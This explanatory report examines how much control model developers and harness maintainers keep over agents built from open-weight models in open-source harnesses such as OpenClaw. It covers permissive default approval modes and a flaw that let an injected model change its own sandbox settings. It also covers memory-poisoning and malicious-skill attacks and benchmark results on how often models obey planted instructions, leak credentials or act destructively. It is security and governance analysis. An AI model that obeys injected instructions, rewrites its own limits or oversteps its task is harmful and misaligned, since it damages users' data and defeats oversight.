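# Open-weight models and open-source agent frameworks: what say do developers keep over autonomy?

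## What can developers normally decide about an AI agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, to complete a task. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents whose models run on machines the companies control, which lets them watch what happens and step in. Other agents combine a model whose weights (its internal numbers) are public with a community-written program that connects the model to files, accounts and a clock. Anybody can download both, and whoever sets up the agent takes over much of the ability to watch it and step in. People disagree about how much say the original developers keep over what such an agent does alone.

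A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and can also alter it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter term. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licence conditions. They describe a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and paid programming interfaces (APIs), to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. The important step for control over agents is making the weights downloadable, because every more limited form of access leaves them with the developer.

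Whoever runs the model also gains a good deal of practical power. With public weights, the deployer (the person or organisation that sets up the agent) can either pay an inference host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access, or self-host on hardware the deployer controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts using rented cloud machines as self-hosting too. Its cost estimates explain why some deployers who are free to download a model still pay a host to run it. At early 2025 prices, the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, cost at least $200,000, even with the weights in a compressed format. By contrast, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek derived from its reasoning model ran on a personal computer.

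### The program around the model

A language model by itself turns text into more text. The harness, also called an agent framework or scaffold, is the program that turns some of that text into actions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that stands between a model's output and any outside action, tracks the work across model calls, limits which actions are possible, and stores memory outside the model.

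The harness runs in a loop. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the history so far and any relevant files. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to send an email. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and carries it out if they allow it. It then adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when somebody interrupts, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. All the harnesses Liu reviewed have such a limit.

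Much of what people mean by autonomy is set in this loop, outside the weights: which actions need a person's approval, which passwords the agent holds, and when it must stop. The choice of model is also set there. A harness that isn't tied to one model provider can swap a hosted model for a local one, which Liu considers an advantage because it keeps institutions from depending on one supplier. The loop also affects ability. Liu cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop raised GPT-3.5's score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored without examples or a loop.

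The word "developer" covers two parties. The model developer trains the model and decides whether to release its weights. The harness maintainers write the harness, set its defaults and publish its updates. Anthropic is both for Claude Code, its coding agent. When somebody runs an open-weight model inside OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works continuously in the background on the user's machine, the model developer and the harness maintainers may have no dealings with each other.

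### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They distinguish this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from what they call agency, which depends on the tools it can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists one scale that grades the agent's task performance and another that grades the role the AI takes towards its user. Feng and colleagues grade the role left to the user. Their scale is the most useful of these for asking who decides an agent's autonomy, because someone has to choose the user's role.

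They illustrate the levels with an agent that researches an economics question. An email inbox serves just as well.

At level 1, the user is an operator. The user opens a message, asks for a draft reply, corrects it and presses send, and the agent acts only when the user requests or approves it. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who splits the inbox work with the agent. The agent drafts answers to routine enquiries while the user writes to clients. Each can see the other's progress, and the user can take over any draft at any time.

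At level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and writes the morning's emails and asks the user for things only the user knows, such as which of two clashing invitations matters more. The user can comment and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent answers mail by itself and stops only when it is stuck or needs consent for an action, such as sending a message with bank details attached. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent answers, files and deletes messages as they arrive, and the user can read the log and switch the whole thing off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

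Unattended operation, where an agent works on a schedule or in response to events while nobody watches, is a related but separate matter. A level 4 agent running overnight will stop at the first message that requires consent and wait until morning. If the deployer deletes the consent rule, the same model with the same tools will keep working through the night.

Commercial products already operate at different levels of autonomy. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information and placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. On business platforms that let customers build their own agents, customers work at level 1 or 2 while building, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, an event such as a new email can trigger the agent to run without human involvement.

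Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's developer can deliberately choose its level of autonomy, whatever the model is capable of. They propose that outside bodies issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy for a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. This scheme suits a product with one identifiable developer. In an open-source harness, a deployer can add a tool at any time, and the person deciding the agent's autonomy may be a home user who doesn't think of themselves as an agent developer.

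Part of an agent's autonomy comes from training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes putting the company's model, Claude, into ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. An agent may therefore stop because a rule in the harness holds an action back or because the model has a trained tendency to ask. Someone who copies the model's weights gets the trained tendency but not the harness rule.

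### What a developer gives up when the weights leave

A model developer that hosts its own model has seven main powers over its use. They fare differently once somebody has downloaded a copy.

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | For a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Train its behaviour | Continues; the developer can retrain at will | The original training stays in the copy, but its holder can change it |
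| Set terms of use | Continues; the developer can close accounts over breaches | The licence still applies, but the developer has no built-in way to see a breach |
| Monitor use | Continues | Ends |
| Limit rates of use | Continues | Ends |
| Revoke access | Continues | Ends |
| Update safeguards | Continues, for all users at once | Ends as a power to impose; the developer can only offer a new version |
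| Withdraw the model | Continues | Ends for every copy already made |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give much the same list and argue that once someone downloads a model, the developer loses each of these later controls over that copy. The holder can then fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards, put it inside an agent with tools and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Their paper argues against releasing the most capable models, but OpenAI, which has released open weights, acknowledges the same loss of control. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models and that the company would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

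Withdrawing published weights still has some effect, because repositories such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies on private disks remain. The losses in the table apply only to the published copies, so a developer that also sells hosted access to the same model keeps all seven powers over its own service.

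### Who holds which power

Combining the choice of harness with the choice of host gives four common arrangements. In the table, "maintainers" are the harness maintainers.

| Arrangement | Train behaviour | Set terms | Monitor use | Limit rates, revoke access | Update safeguards, withdraw model | Set tools, approvals and running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model in the developer's own harness | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer, across whole sessions | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer sets defaults; deployer picks among the options offered |
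| Same model in a community harness | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer, mostly request by request | Model developer | Model developer | Maintainers set defaults; deployer can change them |
| Public weights on an inference host, community harness | Model developer first, then anyone with a copy | Model developer by licence; host for its service | Inference host | Inference host | Inference host, for its own service | Maintainers set defaults; deployer can change them |
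| Public weights, self-hosted, community harness | Model developer first, then deployer | Model developer by licence | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Maintainers set defaults; deployer can change them |

The developer hosts the model in both of the first two arrangements, but it can see less of what the agent does when a customer supplies the harness. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow a piece of work from start to finish. When customers reached the same models through the public API, it saw individual tool calls but could not reliably group them into sessions. It also could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered had taken place, or whether a person later reviewed the output. A developer whose model runs in somebody else's harness can still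 cut the customer off, but it may have little idea how autonomously the customer's agent works.

Even in a developer's own harness, users partly decide how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than less supervision. That seems fair, though the figures cover a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Users often overrode the default, but only within limits that Anthropic chose and could narrow in its next update.

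When an inference host runs a model with public weights, the host gains most of the powers that the developer has lost. Solaiman and colleagues note that a service offering a model over an API can monitor, rate-limit and block its users. The host need not share the developer's intentions, and it may be running a version that someone else has fine-tuned. The deployer holds all the remaining operational powers only if it hosts the model itself.

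Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which are mainly closed models, and seven had public code for their framework or harness. The selection criteria favoured well-known products that work with little configuration, so these counts are weak evidence of what people assemble for themselves.

### Two versions of the claim

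People often claim that developers have no say over agents built from public parts. The strong form of this claim is that once the weights are public and the harness is a community project, no developer has any say over how much the agent does alone. The weaker form is that developers lose control at release but keep influence through what they built. Control here means being able to change or stop a particular agent while it runs. Influence means that earlier choices, in training or in default settings, still affect what the agent does, even though the person using it was free to undo them.

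The table of powers supports the claim that developers lose control, but it doesn't settle whether they keep influence. Toh and Jain write that publishing frontier weights forfeits every safety lever a developer has "after release". This commits them only to the loss of control, because developers can still influence a model through training, which happens before release. OpenAI takes a similar position on its own open models, saying that they should follow its safety policies by default, while other parties make their own decisions about safeguards. The effect of that default depends on how many deployers keep it and how well it holds up in a harness OpenAI never tested.

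The strong form must also hold for both model developers and harness maintainers, who are in different positions. A model developer cannot reach a self-hosted copy unless the deployer comes back for a new version. Harness maintainers often can, because this kind of software needs frequent repairs and new connections. A deployer can refuse an update or rewrite the code, but one who accepts each new version keeps receiving the maintainers' decisions about approvals and limits.

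## How do open-source harnesses let a model act unattended, and who sets the limits?

OpenClaw's maintainers document its settings in detail, so we can trace who decided what an agent running on it may do. Peter Steinberger, a programmer, released the harness in November 2025. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes it as a hobby project that Steinberger built largely by prompting an AI. By the time it was five months old, the project had grown to nearly 2,000 contributors and about 30,000 recorded changes to the code, according to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of a talk Steinberger gave at that time.

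The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on a computer the deployer controls. According to OpenClaw's guide for businesses, the Gateway holds the settings, the passwords and the connections to chat apps. It can run the agent's commands on its own machine, on another computer the deployer has linked to it, or in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Sandboxing is off unless the deployer turns it on.

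### One run from start to finish

A run starts when a message arrives or a timer goes off. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a timer that wakes the agent at a set time and sends the agent's output to a chat, to another web service or nowhere, so an agent can work every night without anybody receiving a report. The scheduler is part of the Gateway, not the model, and OpenClaw stores its jobs in a database so that they survive a restart. Deployers can also switch on a feature called commitments, which OpenClaw says lets the agent pick up follow-ups from ordinary conversation and check in about them later.

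The Gateway then builds the prompt from text files on the deployer's machine. The notes for a May 2026 release mention files for general instructions, tools, persona, facts about the user and memory (OpenClaw, 2026). They also mention a file for the heartbeat, a periodic wake-up in which the agent checks whether anything needs doing. The prompt may also draw on skills, files of instructions and code for particular jobs, such as querying a database. The deployer can edit all of these files and install skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace.

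The deployer also chooses the model. OpenClaw comes with connections to 54 model providers and supports models running locally. Steinberger said in the talk that small models with little training against hidden instructions are a particular worry when they can browse the web or read email. OpenClaw warns users about such set-ups but lets them go ahead.

Next, the model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that moves some files. Whether it can carry out the action depends first on which tools the session has. In a read-only session, the Gateway doesn't offer the model file-editing tools and refuses its shell commands. In other sessions, a deployer who blocks only the editing tools does little to prevent file changes, because shell commands can also make them.

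A separate setting controls whether a shell command runs. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Exec approvals*, lists five modes for this setting, which differ most when the deployer is unavailable.

| Mode | What happens at 3 a.m. to a command the deployer hasn't approved in advance |
|---|---|
| Deny | The Gateway blocks it, as it blocks every command |
| Allowlist | The Gateway blocks it without asking anyone |
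| Ask | The Gateway asks a person; if nobody answers, it blocks the command |
| Auto | A reviewing model allows it once, refuses it or asks a person; if nobody answers, the Gateway blocks it |
| Full | It runs |

OpenClaw's default setting is "full" on the deployer's own machine and "deny" in a sandbox. It also blocks unanswered requests by default, but the deployer can loosen this. These settings take precedence even when the agent inside OpenClaw is Anthropic's Claude Code, which on its own asks for approval of each action. If the deployer's OpenClaw policy is to run everything, Claude Code's commands run without a prompt.

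After the command runs, the Gateway passes the result back to the model and records the action and its outcome in an audit log. The log keeps these records for 30 days but leaves out message contents and file names. Long-term memory is a set of ordinary text files with a searchable index, and each indexed passage is labelled as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source. A background process that tidies memory leaves out the untrusted passages, and runs started by a timer add nothing to long-term memory.

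Those rules address a weakness that IMDA described in May 2026. An attacker could plant two harmless-looking instructions on different days, one to gather financial data in one place and another to back up any gathered data to an outside address. The agent would remember both and combine them later. The labels make this harder, but OpenClaw acknowledges that the tracking covers text that arrives over the network and can miss text from other tools.

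### Who can give the agent orders

Anyone allowed to message an agent can use whatever powers its deployer gave it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each Gateway as belonging to one person or to a team whose members trust each other. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of other users' sessions on the same Gateway. The maintainers don't consider this a flaw, and they advise people who don't trust one another to run separate Gateways.

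OpenClaw's trust model describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." A stranger who sends the agent a direct message gets a pairing code, and the deployer has to approve the connection before they can talk to it. Group chats are riskier. IMDA warned that OpenClaw, once connected to a shared channel, may take instructions from anyone in it.

### A night with mail, files and chat

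Suppose a self-employed decorator runs an open-weight model in OpenClaw on a home computer. The decorator has connected a mailbox and a chat account, installed a skill for sending email, and left the other settings unchanged. The events below are invented, but the settings match OpenClaw's documentation from the second half of 2026.

| Time | What happens | What allowed it | Who chose that |
|---|---|---|---|
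| 00:40 | A supplier's invoice arrives by email, and the agent reads it in a separate session with few tools | The mail trigger and the limits on its sessions | The deployer set up the trigger; the maintainers designed the limits |
| 01:15 | A stranger messages the agent and receives only a pairing code | The rule for unknown senders | The maintainers, by default |
| 02:00 | A run starts with the task of filing the month's invoices | A scheduled job | The deployer |
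| 02:01 | The model proposes a command that renames and moves 40 files, and it runs at once | Command mode "full" | The maintainers, by default |
| 02:02 | The command also moves tax records from a neighbouring folder | Sandboxing off, so the agent has the same file access as the deployer's user account | The maintainers, by default; the deployer chose the account |
| 02:05 | The agent emails a supplier about a missing invoice | The email skill and the mailbox password | The deployer installed one and supplied the other; a third party wrote the skill |
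| 06:00 | A summary appears in the deployer's chat | The job's delivery setting | The deployer |

The decorator made several choices, but the mistake with the tax records depended on two defaults the decorator may never have seen. In "ask" mode, the request at 02:01 would have gone unanswered and the files would have stayed where they were. The invoices would also have stayed unsorted, which is the practical argument for the permissive setting. With a sandbox and a rule allowing the command, the agent could have filed the invoices without reaching the tax records, if the decorator had shared only the invoice folder.

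OpenClaw also has finer controls, though deployers have to look for them. Since version 2026.4.1, a deployer has been able to list the tools that each scheduled job may use. Recurring jobs can also hold standing permission for an exact command, which the deployer can see and revoke. OpenClaw states that after a revocation, the job's next run has to request permission again. A deployer who is available can halt a run by typing a phrase such as "stop openclaw" or "please stop", and in February 2026 OpenClaw added stop phrases in several more languages.

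The model developer doesn't appear in the last column because it supplied none of the settings that let the command run. Training did affect whether the model proposed such a broad command and whether it tried to check first.

### Why two accounts of the defaults disagree

In May 2026, IMDA called OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default". *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on simulated office services, instead describes a deny-by-default policy that lets the agent run only six kinds of command without approval. Both accounts appear to be correct for the versions they describe.

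The paper's comparison of harnesses lists OpenClaw's default as "deny" in a sandbox and "allowlist" on the deployer's own machine. An early code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, introduced those defaults, along with a prompt for any command not on the list. The maintainers replaced them in early April 2026. According to the notes for version 2026.4.2 (OpenClaw, 2026), commands on the deployer's machine now default to "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), with full permission and no prompts. Li and colleagues captured the data for their simulated services between 19 and 27 March, within two weeks of their test runs, so they probably examined a version from before the change. They also recorded that OpenClaw had no equivalent of Gemini CLI's mode for approving everything automatically, though such a mode became OpenClaw's default a few weeks later.

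IMDA published its study on 14 May. A week earlier, OpenClaw version 2026.5.7 came with an edition of *Exec approvals* that describes YOLO as the default unless the deployer tightens it. Besides shell commands, IMDA was also judging the agent's access to every file its user can open and its readiness to act on messages from connected channels. The default inside a sandbox has remained "deny", but a deployer has to turn the sandbox on.

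The April change was a single line in the release notes, listed among the ordinary changes rather than the breaking ones. Installing that update alone would have removed the prompts for a deployer who had never chosen a command policy.

The maintainers defend the default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They assume a single trusted operator, working on their own machine, who would find constant prompts a nuisance. IMDA accepts that safety and usefulness trade off, but argues that people should take the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a setting. The maintainers' reasoning works for an operator who knows what the default permits, but is much weaker for the decorator. OpenClaw became popular partly because it is easy to use without much preparation.

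In May the project added the "auto" mode. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* presents it as a middle way in which a reviewing model may approve a single low-risk command and a person decides the doubtful cases. The announcement suggests running the agent itself on a local model and sending only the reviews to a stronger hosted one, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A deployer who did that would be relying on a model developer's hosted service in an otherwise self-hosted agent. But the maintainers kept auto optional: "We are not changing the default today." In September they released OpenClaw 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes as a major update to features including setup, memory, automations and security. In late November, the documented default was still full permission without prompts.

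A new OpenClaw user therefore starts with the full automatic approval that Claude Code's users have to switch on themselves.

### What maintainers can change in agents already running

OpenClaw added an automatic updater in February 2026 but left it off by default, so someone normally has to request new versions. The project signs its releases, which lets deployers check that a package comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the project. The signature doesn't stop anyone from altering the program afterwards.

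An update can remove permissions as well as add them. When a deployer chooses "always allow" for a command, OpenClaw saves the decision for future runs. Since version 2026.8.1, these approvals have applied only in the folder where the deployer gave them. Older approvals without that restriction stop working after the upgrade, and the update process deletes them. The maintainers thus withdrew permissions that deployers had granted, on machines the maintainers had no access to.

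Some security fixes concern whether the agent can change its own limits. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for editing the Gateway's settings, and code is supposed to block changes to sensitive ones. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that before version 2026.4.20 this protection left out the sandbox policy and the Gateway's login settings, among others. A model tricked by hidden text in an email or on a web page could have changed them if it had access to the tool, which was meant for the owner's use. The fix added to the list of forbidden settings, but according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, the number of settings had grown faster than the hand-kept list. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent may change only settings on a list of permitted ones, though anyone running an older version still has the weaker protection.

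IMDA, citing the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE, counted over 400 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026. More than 100 were rated high severity, and more than ten were rated critical, meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. Steinberger's figures from about the same time cover everything people reported to the project. He counted 1,142 reports, of which 99 were marked critical, about 469 had been published, and 60% had been closed. By late August, OpenClaw said only that it had published "hundreds" of advisories.

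These totals are a poor measure of the danger to a typical deployer. Steinberger pointed out that one flaw with the maximum severity score affected a reduced-permission set-up that hardly anyone uses, and that many reports seemed to come from AI agents. Frequent disclosure can also be a sign of scrutiny. OpenClaw notes that its rival Hermes Agent had published no advisories, although outsiders had recorded vulnerabilities in it. The totals do show how much deployers depend on the maintainers. The project, which relies heavily on volunteers, was receiving nearly 17 reports a day, and Steinberger credited engineers paid by companies, particularly NVIDIA, with helping to work through them.

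### Policing the skill marketplace

The maintainers have their most direct control over ClawHub, because they run it, but they were slow to exercise that control. IMDA cites scans by the security firm Koi that found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 on 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Apple computers. IMDA's study came out in May, but these counts predate the maintainers' tighter rules for installing skills.

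With version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw began blocking some installations by default when a scan found dangerous code or failed to finish. A deployer can override this with the option "dangerously-force-unsafe-install". By August, the project was running three kinds of check on every skill on ClawHub, showing the result on the skill's page and using it to decide whether an installation could proceed. It also offered a command to detect tampering after a skill was installed.

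Scanning is better at finding known malware than at spotting careless mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an audit of 31,132 community skills, which found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them. Most developers of the vulnerable skills presumably meant no harm. Plugins, which add larger functions such as new chat networks, carry a further risk because many run inside the Gateway itself with no sandbox. Moderation on ClawHub doesn't cover skills that a deployer writes or copies from elsewhere.

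### The Foundation, forks and rivals

Steinberger set up the OpenClaw Foundation so that no single company would control the project. It is a US charity with a full-time team and more than thirty sponsors, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent. Red Hat joined in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Vincent Koc, one of the early maintainers, is its chief architect, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

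Some model developers do support the harness. OpenAI, which publishes open-weight models, helps pay for OpenClaw, and NVIDIA and Tencent supply security maintainers. The Foundation stresses that sponsors aren't owners and that the software favours no company's models. A sponsor that wanted stricter approvals could argue for them or pay someone to write the code, but the Foundation would decide what to ship.

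The Foundation's authority covers the official version of OpenClaw, the signature on it and ClawHub, but not copies. OpenClaw's MIT licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute the code without keeping its safeguards. A separately developed version, called a fork, can therefore remove checks or add them. NVIDIA publishes NemoClaw, a distribution of OpenClaw that adds stricter sandboxing at the level of the operating system's core, and IMDA mentions it as a more secure version. Steinberger said, however, that an AI security tool quickly found several ways out of that sandbox.

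Deployers can also leave OpenClaw for another open-source harness, such as ZeroClaw or Nanobot. OpenClaw's maintainers treat Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, as their main competitor. By OpenClaw's own count, Hermes connects to about 31 model providers and 27 chat networks, compared with 54 and 30 for OpenClaw, so many deployers could switch without giving up their model or chat app. Hermes also has a scheduler, and Nous Research's *Cron Internals* lists a scheduling tool that the model can call, so the model can arrange its own next run. Hermes's security policy, which OpenClaw quotes, describes the operating system as the only real barrier against a hostile model, and the deployer has to supply that barrier.

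These alternatives limit what OpenClaw's maintainers could achieve by becoming stricter. If they made approval compulsory for every command, a deployer who objected could edit the code, stay on the previous version or move to another harness. Each option has drawbacks. An old version stops receiving security fixes, and whoever maintains a fork has to copy the fixes across and test them. Several hundred vulnerabilities were recorded in half a year, so maintaining a fork is a lot of work for one person at home but a much smaller burden for a company or a determined group.

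## How much of a model's training still shapes it inside a community harness?

If developers had no say over an agent built from public parts, different models in the same harness, with the same settings and tasks, would go wrong about equally often. Researchers have made this comparison several times since OpenClaw became popular. Most of them hide a hostile instruction in material the agent reads during ordinary work and count how often the agent obeys it. They test the models as released, without trying to remove any safeguards.

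### Five models in OpenClaw

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 test cases set in five kinds of workplace, including a finance office and a law practice. In each case, the agent has a long conversation with a user whose requests are harmless, and encounters a hostile instruction in a skill file, an email or a web page. The attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by putting private data into an outgoing message. The study ran each case three times in every set-up, for a total of 2,520 runs.

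In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against two open-weight models, they succeeded in 60.8% of cases for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and 67.5% for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worst, at 75%. All five models had OpenClaw's standard instructions and tools, so the harness can't explain the 35-percentage-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Sonnet was the safest model in all five workplaces and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable.

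Sonnet never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic's training still works in a harness Anthropic doesn't maintain. But the protection is far from complete, since Sonnet leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so.

Safety training may not explain the whole gap between models, since some may be better at noticing that something is wrong. Wei and colleagues also accessed all five models through APIs, so the scores could partly reflect filters that run on a company's servers and would be missing from a downloaded copy. Even if training strongly affects behavior, the result may not be what developers wanted. OpenAI presumably didn't intend GPT-5.1 to obey three-quarters of these planted instructions.

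Longer conversations made both Sonnet and GPT-5.1 less safe. On a sample of eight finance cases, the rate of unsafe behavior rose from 50% in 10-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn conversations for Sonnet, and from 75% to 95% for GPT-5.1. The deployer decides how long an agent works in one session, and can therefore weaken the effect of training without changing the weights.

### Comparing the model with the harness

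Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet in two other harnesses. The attacks succeeded in 45.8% of cases in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, compared with 40% in OpenClaw. Changing the harness changed the success rate by up to 8.6 points, about a quarter of the spread between models.

These results are weak evidence that the model matters four times as much as the harness. Only Sonnet ran in more than one harness, so GPT-5.1's result might have moved by two points or by thirty. The three harnesses were also fairly similar, since NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw and Nanobot gives the model comparable tools. The 8.6 points are only about ten cases in 120, and some of those could be chance.

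To separate the two influences properly, researchers have to run every model in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, sets out the arithmetic:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect + run-to-run variation

The model effect is a model's average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average across all models minus the overall average. The pairing effect is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than those two effects would predict.

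In August, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026, *HarnessRisk*) tested four open-weight models on 128 cases in each of three community harnesses, running each case three times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the hostile instruction succeeded, with averages calculated from their results.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes Agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
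| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

The model averages span 43 points and the harness averages span 22. The equation attributes about two-thirds of the variation in these twelve results to the model, just under a fifth to the harness, and the rest to the pairing, which here also includes some chance variation. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows why the pairing matters. Its average and OpenClaw's together predict a rate of about 42%, but the actual rate was 54.7%. In Nanobot, GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models.

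These shares apply to four models and three harnesses, and a different selection would change them. The grader was a language model, GPT-5.4, though it agreed with rule-based checks on attack success in about 90% of a sample. Even so, this is much better evidence than the earlier study's 35 and 8.6 points, and it also suggests that the model has more influence.

*Model or Scaffold?*, a November 2026 study of coding ability, attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model and 14% to the harness among models and harnesses that overlapped enough for a fair comparison. Across all 166 of its results, the model appeared to account for only 53% and the harness for 38%. Those figures are misleading because most of the models had run in only one harness and many harnesses had run only one model, so their effects were hard to separate.

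The harness can still sometimes matter more than the model. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 205 risky requests. Kimi K2.5 carried out 50 of them in OpenClaw and 84 in KimiClaw, a hosted edition of OpenClaw that Moonshot built around its own model. Replacing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.4 mini in ordinary OpenClaw changed the total by only ten. Moonshot's edition was thus more compliant overall than the community's, though it blocked all 15 attempts to send data out. Many of the requests it accepted were routine diagnostics, such as listing a computer's network connections, which an attacker or an administrator might want.

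Harnesses seem to affect some models more than others. *The Harness Is the Model* (November 2026) tested how well four models complied with banking rules in five harness designs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy itself, at 82.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed no detectable harness effect. The evidence that the effect differs between models is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). *V³AST-Bench* (October 2026), a study of coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more, while weaker models often caused harm whichever harness they ran in.

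Tests from October also give little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average in both OpenClaw and Nanobot, and more than half the time in NemoClaw. In Claude Code they succeeded a little over 20% of the time, but it lost a good deal of its usefulness. Claude Code also ran only the models it supports natively, so some of its advantage may come from Claude rather than the harness.

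### What the deployer's instructions change

Li and colleagues seem at first to contradict all this. They ran 7,224 trials on simulated email, calendar, document, file and chat services and concluded that "scaffolding" mattered more than the choice of model. They use "scaffolding" to mean two sets of written instructions: skills that explain how to operate each service, and a general sheet with five safety rules and five for carrying out tasks.

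Without these texts, the six models in OpenClaw completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. With both, they completed 39% to 63%, and the best five were within ten points of each other. The gain is probably smaller on unfamiliar work, because Li and colleagues had refined the texts on the same tasks.

Unsafe actions rose along with ability. In the study's 24 safety tasks, a trial counts as unsafe when the agent does serious harm, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails, so an agent that does nothing counts as safe. Without the added texts, the models acted unsafely in at most 4% of these trials, largely because they achieved so little. With both texts, the rate in OpenClaw ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the open-weight GLM-5. GLM-5 also came close to Opus on ordinary tasks, completing 60% of them to Opus's 63%.

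The two kinds of text had opposite effects on safety. In Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of safety trials with only the skills and in 33% with the general sheet added. Changing the harness program usually had less effect than changing the text. With both texts, the rates of unsafe actions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were within three percentage points of the rate in OpenClaw.

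Wei and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured different things. Wei and colleagues left OpenClaw's instructions unchanged and tested how well each model resisted an attacker. Li and colleagues varied the instructions and found that scaffolding had the dominant effect on success at ordinary tasks. Their safety trials include some planted instructions but also cover harm that an agent causes through poor judgement. The 16-point range in unsafe actions between models is uncertain, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

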